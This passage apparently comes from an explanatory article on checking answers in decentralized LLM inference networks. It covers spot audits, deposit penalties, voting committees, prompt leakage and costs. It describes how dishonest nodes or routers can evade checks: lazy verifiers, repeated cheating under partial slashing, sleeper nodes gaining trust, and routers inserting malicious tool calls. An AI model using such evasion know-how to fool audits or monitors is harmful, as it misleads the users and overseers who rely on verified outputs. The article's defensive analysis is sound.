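Checkers may also skip the work, a problem that *It Takes Two* (2024) analyses as the "verifier's dilemma". If all the nodes are honest, every check ends in "success", so a paid checker can report success every time without checking. If all checkers do this, nodes can again lie without being caught. The paper's remedy is peer prediction, which pays checkers according to how their reports compare with one another's. A coordinator can also slip in answers it knows to be false and dismiss any checker that approves them.

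Sampling can take much less work if cheating is frequent. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then asks the provider for a cryptographic proof of how closely its computation matched the promised model. The provider can supply this proof without revealing the model. Even if a proof exposes only 1 percent of the dishonest answers it covers, about 3,000 audits have a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10 percent of queries. The measured loss of throughput was below 1 percent.

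Guo and colleagues assume that providers cheat to save money and therefore cheat often. By the same formula, catching a provider that alters one answer in 10,000 would take about three million audits.

### The penalty that makes lying unprofitable

If nodes leave a deposit, the federation can also try to make lying a losing bet. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, propose a scheme in which a randomly chosen node answers the query and, with probability p, a second node answers it too. If the two answers match, both nodes earn the reward R. If they differ, all the nodes vote on who was wrong, and the loser pays a penalty S. Let C be the cost of computing an answer and r the share of nodes that the attacker controls. Honesty is then every node's best strategy if

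p > C / ((1 − r) × (R + S))

With p = 5 percent and r = 20 percent, the reward plus the penalty must exceed 25 times the computing cost. This looks easy to achieve, since one answer may cost a fraction of a cent to compute.

The formula assumes, however, that an undetected lie earns only the ordinary reward. Zhang and Wang's general theorem allows for a larger gain G, such as a payment from an outsider for altering the answer. Ignoring the small terms for rewards and computing costs, the penalty must then satisfy

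S > G × (chance of escaping) / (chance of being caught)

If a second node checks 5 percent of results and no nodes collude, a lie has a 5 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19, times the gain from lying. If a fifth of the nodes collude, the second node exposes only four in five of the lies it checks. The chance of being caught falls to 4 percent, and the penalty must exceed 24 times the gain. To deter a lie worth $10,000, each node would then have to deposit more than $240,000, which is far beyond the means of someone with a home graphics card.

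The required penalty grows further if a check can miss a false answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that cover only a random sample of a model's computation. In the weakest case, with a 70-billion-parameter model, a proof exposes a single falsified step with probability 3/161. The penalty must then exceed 53.7 times the gain if the federation audits every answer, and 537 times if it audits one in ten. These figures are illustrative, and falsifying a single step would save a node little computation.

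Existing designs often confiscate only part of the deposit, which creates another problem. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, start from the usual rule:

audit rate × share confiscated × deposit ≥ gain from one lie

Suppose the audit rate is 1 percent, the federation confiscates 20 percent of the remaining deposit each time it detects a lie, and each lie gains $1. With a $500 deposit, the expected penalty for a lie is $1, which equals the gain. After the first detected lie, only $400 remains, so the expected penalty for the next lie falls to $0.80 and lying becomes profitable.

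Shang and colleagues calculate that this gap makes repeated cheating profitable in three published designs, by about 1.5 to 8 percent of an honest node's income. One of these designs, *EigenAI* (2026), combines cheap random audits that carry no penalty with formal challenges. In a challenge, a committee re-runs the query, and two-thirds of its members must agree before the node loses any of its deposit.

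Confiscating the whole deposit and expelling the node makes cheating unprofitable, but an honest operator then loses the deposit and its place in the network after a single false alarm. Shang and colleagues instead propose auditing suspicious nodes more often, confiscating a larger share from nodes with bad records, and keeping deposits at risk for a period after a node asks to leave. In a simulation with deliberately weak starting penalties, this cut the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 percent. With a stronger starting penalty of 30 percent of the deposit, the best steady cheating strategy earned nothing. The profit calculations include only the computing cost that a cheater saves, so these results do not cover a node that an outsider pays to lie.

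### More votes mean more readers

Each vote protects the answer but gives another node a copy of the prompt. The following table shows the trade-off in the running example.

| Nodes that receive the query | Chance that attackers control the result | Chance that at least one compromised node reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 49% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 80% |
| 13 | 0.37% | 96% |
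| 21 | 0.015% | 99.5% |

Going from one node to seven makes a false result about one-seventh as likely and a leak four times as likely. No choice of quorum changes the chance of a leak (last column), because nodes read the prompt before they vote. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) states the general rule that agreement protocols protect the correctness and availability of results up to the fault bound but do not control what nodes observe or leak.

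Spot checks expose prompts much less. If the coordinator re-runs answers on its own machine, no additional node sees the prompt. If it sends 5 percent of queries to a second random node, the chance that a compromised node reads a given prompt rises only from 20 to 20.8 percent.

Cryptography can protect some secrets from the nodes that use them. Cachin and colleagues warn that if f nodes may be compromised, the designer must assume that everything those nodes know will leak. They describe splitting a signing key among the nodes so that the group can still produce signatures but no f nodes learn anything about the key. Running a model on encrypted prompts is far harder. Larin and colleagues note that encrypted computation takes seconds to minutes even for a miniature image classifier that normally needs microseconds.

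For now, a federation can send sensitive prompts to a single vetted node, because a leak can't be undone, and use committees only for queries that may become public. The vetted node could still return a false answer, but a trusted re-run can detect it.

Harm can also come from the service that passes messages between users and nodes. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such routers. Nine inserted malicious tool calls into the models' replies, and 18 misused login credentials that passed through them. A router can alter an answer even after seven honest nodes have agreed on the right one. If each node signs its answer, the user's own software can check the signatures, reject any altered answer and count the votes, but the router can still read the messages. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running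 routers inside attested hardware, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### What each defence costs

The computation needed for full replication grows with the number of nodes. Larin and colleagues attribute 35 parts of their network's 40-fold computation to writing answers and about five to ranking them. Reaching a result adds at least two to five seconds, even for simple queries. They suggest returning the most trusted node's answer at once and improving it while the other nodes finish processing the query. But an attacker would try to make a sleeper node the most trusted one, and a user may act on its answer before the correction arrives.

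*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* reports that larger evaluator panels gave evaluators lower and less predictable rewards but hardly changed the pay of the nodes that wrote the answers. A federation that enlarges its panels for safety may therefore have to pay more to keep honest evaluators.

Spot checks after delivery do not delay the user. Schemes that allow time for challenges make the user wait until the challenge period ends, which Zhang and Wang consider a drawback for real-time use. Trusted hardware slows inference by about 20 percent on Nvidia's H100 processors, according to a measurement that Guo and colleagues cite. It also limits the federation to particular chips.

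The next table compares three defences with having no defence, over a million queries in the running example. It assumes that honest nodes are always right, compromised nodes lie whenever they can, re-runs detect every lie, and expelled nodes never return.

| Method | Model runs per query | Wrong answers | Prompts that compromised nodes can read | Prompts that the trusted machine reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
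| One random node, no checks | 1 | 200,000 | 20% | None |
| Committee of seven, quorum of four | 7 | 28,000 | 80% | None |
| One random node, 5% re-run after delivery | 1.05 | About 400 | Up to 20% | 5% |
| One random node, every answer re-run before delivery | 2 | None | Up to 20% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, spot checks allow about one-seventieth as many wrong answers as committees, for less than a sixth of the computation. Their advantage comes from expelling nodes, which the committees in the table never do. Committees could also expel nodes that lose a vote, but without a trusted re-run, attackers would sometimes win the vote and expel honest nodes. The "up to" is there because some nodes may never lie and only collect prompts, which no re-run can detect.

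Re-running every answer saves computation if checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, as with Token-DiFR. Otherwise, the machine doing the checks could answer the queries itself. For high-stakes actions, the coordinator can re-run every answer before delivering it, and spot-check the rest.

If the system relies on a single trusted checker, an attacker who compromises it can approve every false answer and expel every honest node, which is worse than controlling 2.8 percent of committees. A quorum of three separately operated machines tolerates one compromised checker if all three re-run each sampled answer and two must agree before the coordinator expels a node. With a 5 percent sample, this takes 1.15 model runs per query instead of 1.05, but two more machines read the sampled prompts.
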